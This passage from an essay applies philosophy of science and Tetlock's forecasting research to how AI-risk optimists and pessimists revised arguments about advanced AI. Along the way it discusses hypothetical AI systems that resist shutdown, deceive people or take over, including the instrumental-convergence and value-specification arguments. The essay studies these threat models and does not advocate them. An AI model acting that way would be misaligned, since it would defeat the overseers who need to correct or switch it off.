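# Judging revised arguments about AI risk by one standard: optimists, pessimists and ad hoc rescue

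## What the two camps argued before language models, and what counts as an ad hoc rescue

The debate about AI risk concerns whether machines more capable than people would escape human control, with irreversible results. Most of its main arguments date from before 2020, when the public could not yet talk to large language models. Developers train these models on a vast amount of human writing to continue text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The models have not closely matched what either side expected, and people on both sides have since revised their arguments.

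Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, sharply criticized such adjustments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published that November. They focused on Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they regard as the central figure of the AI safety community, and his colleague Nate Soares, who together wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that whenever new evidence seems to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two reply that their theory allowed for it all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or whether the claims were always too vague to be proved wrong.

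They do not ask the same question of their own side. Optimists also published confident arguments before 2020 about how far off human-level AI was and who would be in charge of it. Audits of those arguments seem to be rarer, though this is only an impression. The matching accusation is that optimists dropped objections that had aged badly without saying so. That may be true of only some of them, and settling it requires checking each person's record.

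### The two camps and their central claims

In this report, a pessimist thinks that advanced AI built by foreseeable methods is likely to cause a catastrophe that humans cannot reverse. An optimist thinks that this risk is very small, or that ordinary engineering and institutions can handle it. Optimism is different from doubting what AI can do. Someone can expect machines to outperform people at everything within ten years and still be an optimist, and a person who thinks the field oversells its products may have no view on what a superintelligence would do.

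In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, the philosopher of science Lakatos (1973) used the term "hard core" for the central claims that adherents of a body of theory protect from refutation. The two definitions above can serve as candidate hard cores, but neither camp has an agreed creed, and it would be easy to define either one unfairly. Barnett and colleagues summarize Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are stronger than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Someone can be a pessimist and believe much less than that. In particular, pessimism doesn't seem to require that AIs have alien preferences. One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, called the alienness a red herring because a single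 human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, since people's preferences overlap only in part. A fair version of the core therefore leaves out how strange the machines would be and whether literally everyone dies.

Barnett and colleagues state the optimists' positive case well. They expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, as makers produced one version after another, watched what went wrong and fixed it. They expect this because they think AI will go through a long period when it can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer anyone.

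Each core had more specific claims around it, which Lakatos called the protective belt. Adherents may change these claims when evidence goes against them. Before 2020, pessimists argued that value specification, also called value identification, is hard. This is the problem of giving a machine a usable function that ranks outcomes as humans would. They worried that a powerful machine would sacrifice whatever its makers had left out. They also argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Many, though not all, expected a sudden takeoff, meaning a sudden passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI.

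The claim that engineers would get no second chance fit naturally with the expectation of a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares still make this claim in their 2025 book, writing that methods for aligning a machine's goals with human ones must work "on the first try" once the machine is strong enough to win. But they no longer base it on speed. They answer the objection that capabilities might rise slowly by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers when fully grown, however long they took to grow. If that answer is right, the core pessimist argument would still hold in a slow takeoff.

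Optimists had their own protective belt of arguments. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni each argued that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, doubted that anyone would build such a powerful machine without safeguards. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines have no drive to dominate. They reasoned that intelligence is an ability to pursue goals and does not supply them. People associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave living things an instinct for survival, but AI systems never went through it and had no need to evolve such an instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun pointed to female Asian elephants,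 which are clever and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and suggested that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expected AI weapons and lost jobs, and allowed that armies of superintelligent robots might at worst fight a third world war, but they said that even then "the robots will remain under our command".

This partly misses the pessimists' argument, because instrumental convergence never depended on a survival instinct. A machine with any long task to finish has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether or not it evolved. Still, evidence can count for or against Zador and LeCun's claim. If systems that nobody had bred for survival resisted shutdown, a defender of their 2019 argument would have to add something to it.

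### What language models changed

Few people in either camp had planned for the order in which AI abilities arrived. Fluent conversation and a good deal of everyday common sense came first, in products that millions of people use daily, and general scientific ability came later. Pessimists who had pictured a machine brilliant at engineering but obtuse about human wishes now had to discuss one that could explain what a person meant by a request before it could do much original science. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither the language-model approach nor how easy it would be to get friendly behaviour out of such capable systems. The pace of progress was at least as awkward for optimists, because capabilities rose faster than most people on either side had expected, which weakened arguments that relied on advanced AI being far off. By 2026 the debate had moved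 from whether machines would ever converse or write working software to how far anyone could trust them to act alone.

Both camps could still keep their core claims and change the belt of supporting assumptions around them. A pessimist can say that a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence of how a much stronger system would behave, and an optimist can say that arriving early does not make machines any less manageable. Philosophers of science have argued at length about when such changes are acceptable.

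### Popper's complaint and Lakatos's amendment

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. He contrasted Einstein's general relativity, which Arthur Eddington's observations of starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse could have refuted, with Freud's psychoanalysis, which faced no comparable test. In his example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst can explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation of the same desire. The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares is likewise that their theory rules nothing out.

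Popper knew, however, that scientists seldom test a theory alone. They derive a prediction from the theory together with auxiliary hypotheses, about their instruments for instance, or about which other bodies are in the neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the logic. Write H for the hard core, A for the auxiliary claims and O for the observation they jointly predict:

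1. If H and A, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore, not both H and A.

The conclusion leaves a choice, since giving up either H or A is enough to satisfy it.

Popper let scientists blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption (A) only if its replacement yielded new predictions that could themselves fail. A replacement that yields none is ad hoc. His example was Marxists, who had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that common ownership would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, they blamed counter-revolutionaries, for example, without specifying what these had done or what anyone should expect next. Popper also condemned "re-interpreting the theory ad hoc in such a way that it escapes refutation". This matters a good deal in the AI debate because it means a restatement can be an ad hoc rescue even if it adds no new assumptions.

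Lakatos thought Popper's rule was too strict because good scientists don't drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. They call the contradicting fact an anomaly and invent a hypothesis to explain it. If the hypothesis fails, they ignore the anomaly and work on something else. Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, and he called such a series a research programme. Scientists can normally protect the core by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it, and each change is judged by whether it leads to new predictions.

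The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a research programme is progressive if its revisions meet two conditions. A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts something that the old version did not, and that neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom would have led anyone to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those new predictions turn out to be true. A programme is degenerating if its revisions predict nothing new or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought Marxism went wrong in both ways, because its early predictions were bold and false and its later explanations were all "cooked up after the event".

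An ad hoc rescue is a change to a supporting claim that protects the core claim from contrary evidence without making any new prediction. The definition applies equally to optimists and pessimists.

Because novelty depends on what rivals expect, a successful prediction can be strong evidence against one rival view and no evidence against another. Suppose a pessimist predicted in 2010 that powerful general-purpose machines would arrive within decades. The prediction was risky against people who thought such machines were centuries away, so its success would count against their view. It would not help settle the pessimist's disagreement with an optimist who expected the same machines but thought they would behave well.

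### Neptune and Vulcan

The standard illustration comes from astronomy, where one man made the same move twice with opposite results.

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century knew that Uranus was departing from the path predicted by Newton's laws. Friedrich Bessel tried altering the core. He suggested in the 1820s that gravity might vary from one body to another, but experiments went against the idea and astronomers had abandoned it by the 1840s (Lahav and Massimi 2014, *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*). Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England altered the belt instead. Each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. On 23 September 1846 observers in Berlin, working from Le Verrier's figures, found an object near the predicted place that was missing from a new star map. The night ended before they could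 detect any motion, but they saw at the start of the next night that the object had moved, so it was not a star that the mapmaker had overlooked (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

Mercury's orbit has an anomaly too. Its closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian theory can account for (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned as he had before and proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. The planet was soon named Vulcan, and a country doctor reported seeing it. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, and used his report to compute an orbit and announce dates on which Vulcan would cross the face of the Sun. When it failed to appear, he adjusted the orbit and announced new dates. Over two decades observers claimed a dozen or more sightings, but according to Nautilus'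 *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (2016) nobody replicated any of them. In November 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with general relativity, so this time the Newtonian core had to change.

When they were proposed, the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both protected Newton's laws from contrary evidence and told astronomers where to look, so neither was ad hoc in Popper's sense. Even Le Verrier's later adjustments to the Vulcan hypothesis gave new dates that could be tested, though these predictions failed. The two hypotheses differ on Lakatos's second condition, that some of the new predictions come true, which nobody could have applied to Vulcan in 1859. A revision is therefore not illegitimate just because it was made after the evidence came in, since Neptune was such a revision. A revision can also pass Popper's test and still belong to a series whose new predictions fail.

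Le Verrier believed in the planet Vulcan until he died. So did James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids who thought he had seen it during the eclipse of 1878. Nautilus presents this as a story about how hope and expectation limit what even excellent scientists can accept. A refusal to retract is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, in astronomy or in arguments about AI. Keeping Newton's theory was not foolish either. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep it through the decades when it could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, until Einstein offered a better one.

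Some pessimists would reject this way of judging their case. Another reader who answered Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical and not empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is partly right, since a hard core by itself often entails no observation. Newton's laws, for example, don't predict what the night sky will look like until someone adds the positions and masses of the planets. But pessimists offered the supporting claims as reasons to believe the core, and some of those claims can be tested well before any catastrophe, such as claims about how hard it would be to convey human values to a machine. If such a claim fails, there is less reason to believe the core, even though no observation has refuted it. The same applies to an optimist who argued that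 human-level AI was far off.

Lakatos said that research programmes may take decades to succeed, and that it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating one and try to make it progressive. But he thought intellectual honesty requires people to keep the record public. In the AI debate, that would mean at least saying which of their earlier claims they no longer hold.

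## One test for restatements, retractions and silence

A public record of past claims is useful only if readers can tell a reasonable revision from a rescue. Six questions help with that, and they can be put to an optimist or a pessimist without changing a word:

1. Did the person make the claim in writing, as support for the core belief?
2. Did later evidence bear on it?
3. What did its author say the next time it mattered?
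4. Does the replacement rule out anything that the old claim allowed?
5. Has anyone checked that prediction?
6. Did the author's confidence in the core change?

The claim should be in writing because people misremember their own forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for nearly twenty years. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book by the economist Collins, reports that the experts recalled their forecasts as closer to the truth than they had been. The claim must also have supported the core of the argument, since the failure of a passing remark doesn't weaken that core.

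A reader can apply Lakatos's two conditions for a progressive revision by asking what the replacement claim rules out and whether anyone has checked. Suppose a pessimist wrote in 2014 that any machine able to write software would resist being switched off, and suppose that machines then wrote software and mostly did not resist. The replacement "They will resist once they can plan over several weeks" rules out a machine that plans over several weeks and lets people switch it off. "They will resist once they are advanced enough" rules out nothing until its author says how advanced. Similarly, an optimist who wrote that neural networks could not plan, and who now says that they cannot really plan, has to explain what a network would need to do to count as really planning.

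Some replacement claims make a definite prediction about machines that don't exist yet. Nobody can have checked such a prediction, so the claim deserves no credit so far. This is a milder fault than predicting nothing, because the claim could still earn credit later.

It is worth judging how openly people revise their claims separately from how well they respond to evidence, because a person can do one well and the other badly. Someone who openly retracts a claim but keeps exactly the same confidence in the core, without offering any new reason for it, is being candid but is still rescuing the core. Someone else may silently drop a claim and become less confident, which is a reasonable response to the evidence but doesn't help anyone who read the original claim.

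In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test, in which rival schools of thought agree in advance how much each will change its mind if a given event happens. They call this agreement a Bayesian reputational bet. The schools would then keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to give people an incentive to honor the bets. This is better than questioning people afterwards, because nobody can adjust the terms once the result is known. Optimists and pessimists mostly made no such agreements about AI before 2020, so anyone judging them now has to infer the terms from what they wrote.

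### Taking a claim back

The study of dialogue has a precise way to distinguish retracting a claim from merely ceasing to make it. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin modelled argument as a game in which each speaker has a store of commitments. Rules determine which moves add or remove a statement, and a speaker removes a statement S by declaring "no commitment S". The philosopher Douglas Walton asks whether such a commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does. Hamblin took the second view, which suits the AI debate because readers can check what people said and did but not what they privately believed.

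In Hamblin's game, either player can keep retracting forever, so neither can rely on anything the other has granted. Krabbe (1999) describes this flaw in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, which summarizes and extends his 1995 book with Walton. Forbidding retraction would be worse. A critical discussion aims to resolve a dispute, which ends only when one side gives up the thesis or the other gives up its doubt. Every successful discussion therefore contains at least one retraction, and Krabbe remarks that someone who never retracts, even when faced with cogent arguments, would hardly count as a reasonable participant.

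Walton and Krabbe permit retraction but attach consequences to it. In Krabbe's running example, Peter claims that the fine skating weather will last, because John says that the almanac says so. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to some weather reports instead. He can then no longer use John's testimony either, since it mattered only as evidence of what the almanac contained. He keeps his thesis, but it now depends on the weather reports alone.

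Pessimists and optimists can do what Peter did. Someone who loses an argument can keep its conclusion if another argument supports it. After a colleague, Chris Reed, commented on the paper, Krabbe added that giving up one reason requires giving up another only if the two work jointly, as John and the almanac did. Reasons that support the conclusion independently can be kept. These rules determine which arguments a person may still use, but not how confident the person should be with one argument fewer, which is a matter of probability.

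Three more distinctions in Krabbe's paper help in reading old texts about AI. The first is between an assertion, which its author must defend if challenged, and a mere concession, which the author lets the other side use. A pessimist who assumed a sudden takeoff to keep an example simple conceded it without asserting it, and has little to explain if takeoff turns out to be slow. Krabbe also separates doubt from denial. Someone who withdraws the claim that human-level AI is a century away has not claimed that it is near. The third distinction is between commitments that people state in the discussion and "dark-side" commitments, which they may not know they have and others can only guess from their background and behavior. A restatement of the form "this is what I meant all along" appeals to a dark-side commitment. It may be sincere, since discussion often helps people find out what they think,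 but it needs support from something the author wrote before the evidence came in.

Krabbe would not require people to justify withdrawing an assertion, at least within the same discussion, because they are giving in to their opponent. That seems a sensible rule for the AI debate too, because cross-examining people who admit mistakes gives others a reason to keep quiet about theirs.

Philosophers of language also study retraction. John MacFarlane treats it as a speech act that takes back an earlier one, and he proposes a rule for when speakers must perform it. *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction* explains the rule with MacFarlane's own example. Joey, aged ten, says that fish sticks are tasty, but at twenty he no longer likes them. On MacFarlane's view, the truth of the remark depends on the standpoint of whoever is assessing it, so Joey must take it back at twenty. On a rival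 view, contextualism, the remark was about Joey's tastes when he was ten, so it is still true and he has nothing to retract.

The disagreement about Joey also applies to old claims about AI. An optimist who wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence of machines deceiving people could fairly say that the sentence was about the evidence in 2015 and remains true. An optimist who wrote that no machine would deceive people before 2050 has no such defence if a machine deceives someone in 2025, because the sentence was about the world and is false from every standpoint. Some philosophers deny that speakers have any general duty to retract, and some experimental results support them. Even if they are right, Lakatos's demand for a public record gives people who argue about catastrophes a separate reason to retract.

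Retraction changes what other people may rely on. According to *Actually Scratch That*, speech acts like promising, ordering and asserting give people new obligations and entitlements, or remove old ones. A woman who tells her host that a friend will arrive in fifteen minutes gives him a reason to set the table. If she takes it back, he can stop. But she cannot then claim that she never said the friend was coming, because retracting a statement leaves it true that she made it. Krabbe likewise distinguishes retraction from disputes about whether someone said a thing at all. The written record can refute "I never said it" but not "I was wrong to say it".

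Silently dropping a claim doesn't remove it from Hamblin's store, and people who relied on it can go on doing so. A politician who read an optimist's reassurance in 2016 can't know that its author would no longer offer it, and a student who learned a pessimist's argument from an old essay is in the same position. Silence also lets the author return to the claim if the evidence turns in its favor, or say later that he never placed much weight on it. An explicit retraction makes both of these harder.

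### When silence counts as evidence

Proving that someone silently dropped a claim takes more work than accusing them of it. The accuser has to show that the person made the claim, stopped making it on occasions when it was relevant, and never retracted it. The last part is the easiest to refute, because a single paragraph retracting the claim in a forgotten interview is enough.

One missing statement shows very little. The interviewer may not have asked, an editor may have cut the answer, or the author may have had limited time and used it for a better argument. *Predicting the Past*, an article on historical method, points out more generally that gaps in a record have many causes, and the silence of the people involved is only one of them.

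Silence about an old argument is stronger evidence that someone has stopped using it when he would otherwise have been likely to mention it. For example, an optimist might be equally likely to have kept using an argument or to have stopped. If he still used it, he would mention it in six out of ten interviews on AI risk, and if he had stopped, he would never mention it. One interview without the argument then raises the probability that he has stopped from 50% to about 71%. Five such interviews raise it to about 99%, because a person who still used the argument would leave it out five times running only about once in a hundred (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). But if he would have mentioned it in only one interview out of ten while still using it, the same five omissions raise the probability to only about 63%.

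The calculation treats the interviews as independent, but often they are not. Five interviews on a tour for a book about something else are closer to one occasion than to five. An omission is most telling when the old claim is hard to avoid, as when the author returns to the same question and lists his reasons, publishes a new edition of the same text, or hears the old claim quoted to him and answers with a different one. Even then, the record shows only that he stopped making the claim, not why he stopped or that he meant to hide anything.

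Someone searching for silence is also likely to find it, because there is always much that people did not say. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues that historians should make explicit predictions about the past and test them, which few have considered doing. An auditor of the AI debate could guard against this problem in the same way, by writing down, before reading an author's later work, where the old claim should appear if the author still held it. The auditor should also search as hard for retractions by opponents as for retractions by allies.

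### How far confidence should move

The last of the six questions is whether confidence in the core changed. Simple arithmetic shows why it usually should, at least by some amount. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

An optimist believes that three independent barriers stand between advanced AI and catastrophe. Each has a 0.3 chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail, so the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. Then experience shows that one barrier does not exist, and the risk becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

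A pessimist believes in two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of leading there. The chance that neither does is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the risk is 75%. If one route turns out to be closed, the risk falls to 50%.

The pessimist's and the optimist's revisions are similar in size when measured in odds. The pessimist's odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 3, and the optimist's rise by a factor of about 3.6. In percentage points, the pessimist's estimate moves much further, 25 points against about 6, even though the optimist's has more than tripled. Comparing percentage points alone would make optimists look steadier than they are, because they start near zero.

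Either person might want to keep the old number. The optimist would have to argue that each of the two remaining barriers fails only about 16% of the time, rather than the 30% he gave before. The pessimist would have to raise the estimate for the remaining route from 50% to 75%. These changes may be reasonable if there is new evidence for them, but making them only to restore the old total is an ad hoc rescue.

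A more tempting reply is that there was always another barrier, which the optimist had not mentioned. Suppose that it also fails 30% of the time. Then the risk before the bad news should have been 0.3⁴, about 0.8%, and it has now risen to 2.7%. The optimist can keep the published number this way, but he still has to admit that the news made things worse. The pessimist who remembers a third route with probability 0.5 is in the same position, because his earlier figure should have been 87.5% and has now fallen to 75%.

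These calculations assume independence. If the barriers tend to fail together, for instance because one careless company is responsible for all of them, 2.7% was too low from the beginning. If the pessimist's routes both depend on the same doubtful assumption, losing one may be a reason to lower the probability of the other.

In the first example the claims were premises from which each person worked out a level of risk. Often a claim is related to the core differently, as something that one would expect to see if the core were true. Let H be the hard core of some view, and suppose that its holder gives it a probability of 0.5. Let A be a supporting claim with an 80% chance of being true if H is true and a 50% chance if H is false. In symbols, P(A|H) = 0.8 and P(A|not H) = 0.5. Now A proves false. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

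P(H|not A) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

So the core is doubtful but not refuted. If the holder replies that A was never part of H, meaning that H gave no more reason to expect A than the denial of H did, then P(A|H) becomes 0.5 as well. The calculation then gives (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, which leaves confidence in H unchanged.

Both calculations are correct. The two sides can accept the same theorem and evidence and still disagree completely, because they disagree about what H implied before anyone knew whether A was true. Documents can help answer that historical question.

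The reply also removes the support that A would have given H if A had turned out to be true. With the original numbers, the truth of A would have raised the probability of H from 0.5 to about 0.62, but with P(A|H) set to 0.5, it would have stayed at 0.5. The present probability of H must equal the average of its two possible future values, weighted by how likely each is (0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29 ≈ 0.5), so if one result would have raised it, the other must lower it. A person who used to present A as a reason to believe H therefore cannot say, once A fails, that it was irrelevant. This applies equally to an optimist who cited the limits of machines as a reason for calm and a pessimist who cited machines' stupidity about human wishes as a reason for alarm.

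Evidence about AI seldom shows conclusively that A is false. Someone who is only 70% sure that A has failed should take a weighted average of the two results, 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.38. Disputing the evidence can reduce the change but cannot remove it unless the evidence is worthless.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock asked experts to do something very close to this second calculation, then checked whether they followed it. He recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had given him more than 80,000 probability estimates, usually spread across three possible outcomes per question, such as the status quo continuing or a change in either direction. Tetlock published the project in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes it as the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise.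 The experts did not do well. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a later exchange about Tetlock's work, observes that many intelligent and well-informed experts have trouble beating a random guess about future events, so a failed forecast is no great disgrace.

For part of the study, Tetlock also asked experts how likely an outcome would be if their own understanding of the situation was right, and how likely if the main rival understanding was right. These probabilities correspond to P(A|H) and P(A|not H). Because the experts gave them in advance, they could not decide afterwards what their theory had implied. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock could compute how much each expert should have changed their confidence in that theory and compare this with how much they did.

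Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's labels to divide the experts by style of thinking into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand schemes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when the result surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. In the example above, where confidence should fall from 50% to 29%, a typical fox would stop at about 37% and a typical hedgehog at about 46%.

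Experts who had been wrong gave reasons for keeping their views. Some said that the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset a sound analysis. Others said that they had almost been right, or that they were wrong only about the timing and would still be proved right. Some argued that they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one. Others said that politics is too unpredictable for one outcome to prove much, or that unlikely things sometimes happen.

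Any of these can be true. Unlikely things do happen, and a conditional forecast applies only if its conditions are met. The pattern is suspicious because it is selective. People whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. Both camps in the AI debate can use the same excuses. A pessimist can say that the catastrophe is only late, or that a false alarm was the safer mistake. An optimist can attribute an alarming incident to an unusual shock, or say that nobody could have predicted how quickly machines would improve. Under the six questions, an author can still give these answers but must say what they now rule out.

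Tetlock also tested whether experts judge evidence by what it supports. In three of the studies behind *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he asked specialists to react to imaginary discoveries in historical archives that bore on how history might otherwise have gone. He varied what the documents showed to compare how specialists with the same views responded to welcome and unwelcome findings from the same kind of source. They were more critical of the unwelcome findings, and doubted whether the documents were authentic or representative. He concluded that, because of such defences, experts learn slowly from history and rarely leave their theoretical camps.

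Some extra suspicion of surprising evidence is rational. A person with good reasons for a belief should think it fairly likely that a document contradicting it is a forgery. This justifies accepting some results less readily than others, but not calling a method worthless when its result is unwelcome and sound when its result is welcome. An optimist who dismisses laboratory tests in which a model misbehaves because the tests are artificial should not cite equally artificial tests in which it behaves well. Pessimists should not do the reverse.

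Krabbe gives an example of the mistake. Wilma says that the fine skating weather will hold, because the almanac predicts a good skating season. Bruce answers that the almanac also predicts a storm. Wilma then asks why anyone should trust the almanac. She may ask this, but doing so gives up her own argument, and she has to look for another.

Tetlock's findings are a reason to expect belief defence from both camps, but they don't show that any particular person in the AI debate has engaged in it. His experts were also easier to score because they gave probabilities for events with deadlines, while many of the old claims about AI include no probability or deadline.

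### Objections to a single standard

Optimists sometimes describe themselves as critics with no theory of their own. On this view, the pessimist proposes an elaborate chain of events and the optimist only points out weak links. If a criticism turns out to be mistaken, the optimist can withdraw it, because there was no core theory to protect.

Krabbe's account of dialogue supports part of this. In the simplest kind of dispute, the opponent of a thesis doubts it without denying it, and so has nothing to prove. But someone who only doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe has no basis for saying that the risk is very small, since being unconvinced is compatible with a risk of 30%. An optimist, as the term is used here, does assert that the risk is very small or manageable, and the objections are part of the justification for that estimate. Like the barriers in the first example, each objection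 would rule out the catastrophe if it were right, so losing one should raise the estimate. A true agnostic has no estimate to raise, but also can't reassure anyone that the risk is small.

People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One argument for placing it on the pessimists is that some of them want governments to stop developers from building a valuable technology, and whoever demands drastic measures should show that they are necessary. A pessimist's failed argument would then be serious, while an optimist's failed objection would change little, because the optimist asks for nothing. The argument for placing the burden on the developers and their defenders is that they are exposing everyone to a danger that most people never agreed to. They should therefore have to show that the danger is small, as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. In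 that case, the optimist's failures would be the serious ones.

Each argument appeals to a principle that people accept in other fields. Krabbe's account of presumption helps to explain why the arguments end in stalemate. A presumption is a claim that stands until someone justifies withdrawing it, and whoever challenges it takes on the burden of proof. It has this force because both parties accepted it at the outset or because their field generally holds it. The two camps share no such presumption, since optimists presume that new technologies should go ahead and pessimists presume that nobody should gamble with other people's lives.

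The six questions do not depend on who wins the argument over the burden of proof. People use a burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, not how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Take the pessimist whose confidence fell from 50% to 29%. One official might restrict AI only if catastrophe were more likely than not, and another might permit it only if the risk were below 1%. At 29%, the first would permit AI and the second would restrict it, but neither would have any reason to report the figure as 50%.

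Revisions can still have very unequal practical effects. If a government has decided to act at any risk above 5%, an optimist who moves from 2.7% to 9% crosses that threshold, while a pessimist who moves from 75% to 50% stays above it. That may justify checking some claims more urgently than others, but it doesn't exempt anyone from revising.

The strongest objection is that a camp, unlike a person, has no commitment store and cannot retract anything. Suppose that 60 out of 100 prominent optimists used a certain argument in 2015 and only 20 out of 100 use it now. The totals would be the same whether 40 people silently dropped the argument or 40 of its users retired and were replaced by newcomers who had never believed it. In the second case, nobody silently dropped anything. A camp may also lose members because they retract and change sides, which makes those who remain look more stubborn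 than the original group was.

The only remedy is to follow named people over time and ask the six questions of each. Claims about a whole camp have to wait until there are enough individual records, and those records can't be chosen for being the most embarrassing. If an old argument fails, newcomers who cited it with approval are accountable too, because they also asserted it.

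## Yudkowsky and Soares on specifying human values

Critics have probably attacked the pessimists' restatement about human values more often than any other. Before 2020, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a lot about how hard it would be to tell a machine what people want. Language models then proved fairly good at doing what people want, and Yudkowsky and Soares replied that telling the machine had never been the main difficulty. They developed their arguments at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and their colleague Rob Bensinger has defended the same position. Barnett (2023) collected many of the old passages that critics rely on in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He posted it on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this dispute took place, two years before he and his Mechanize co-founders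 published their essay.

### Genies, brooms and utility functions

The earliest of the main texts, Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines someone in a wheelchair whose aged mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs by some physically possible route. The Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so its owner shows it a photo of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because people care about far more than they think to mention, and some terrible route stays open however many restrictions the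 owner adds.

In the September 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger addressed the objection that a superintelligence would be too clever to keep following a badly written goal. In the passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger answers that programmers have to write the goal at the start, before they fully understand human values. They could tell the machine to adopt better values once it understands them, but they would have to code that instruction too, and the machine contains no separate mind that knows what they meant by it.

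Yudkowsky gave a talk in 2016 on why to expect alignment (making a machine's goals match human ones) to be hard. He told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome). The AI pursues a high score, with disastrous results.

In a talk the next year, Soares used Disney's film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cares about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a process by which a machine learns what people value, and in making sure that the part of the machine that chooses actions pursues those values.

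### Barnett's argument

In his post, written a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett separates three achievements that people easily confuse. A machine understands human values if it has the knowledge somewhere inside it. People have specified those values if they have a function they can use to rank outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would. A machine cares about the values if it acts to promote them. Understanding alone doesn't give people a specification, since a machine that knows right from wrong might lie about it or stay silent. A specification doesn't make a machine care either, since someone still has to connect the function to whatever drives the machine.

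His argument has four steps:

1. MIRI said that specifying human values would be hard, and gave this as a reason to expect alignment to be hard.
2. GPT-4 answers most moral questions sensibly, and it generally does what a user means even where that differs from what the user literally wrote.
3. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer, so people can use its judgments.
4. Specification therefore looks easier than MIRI said, and MIRI should expect alignment to be easier too.

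For the first step he cites, among other things, a 2016 paper in which Soares warns that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites the page on value identification from Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. That page describes the complexity of human values as a central difficulty.

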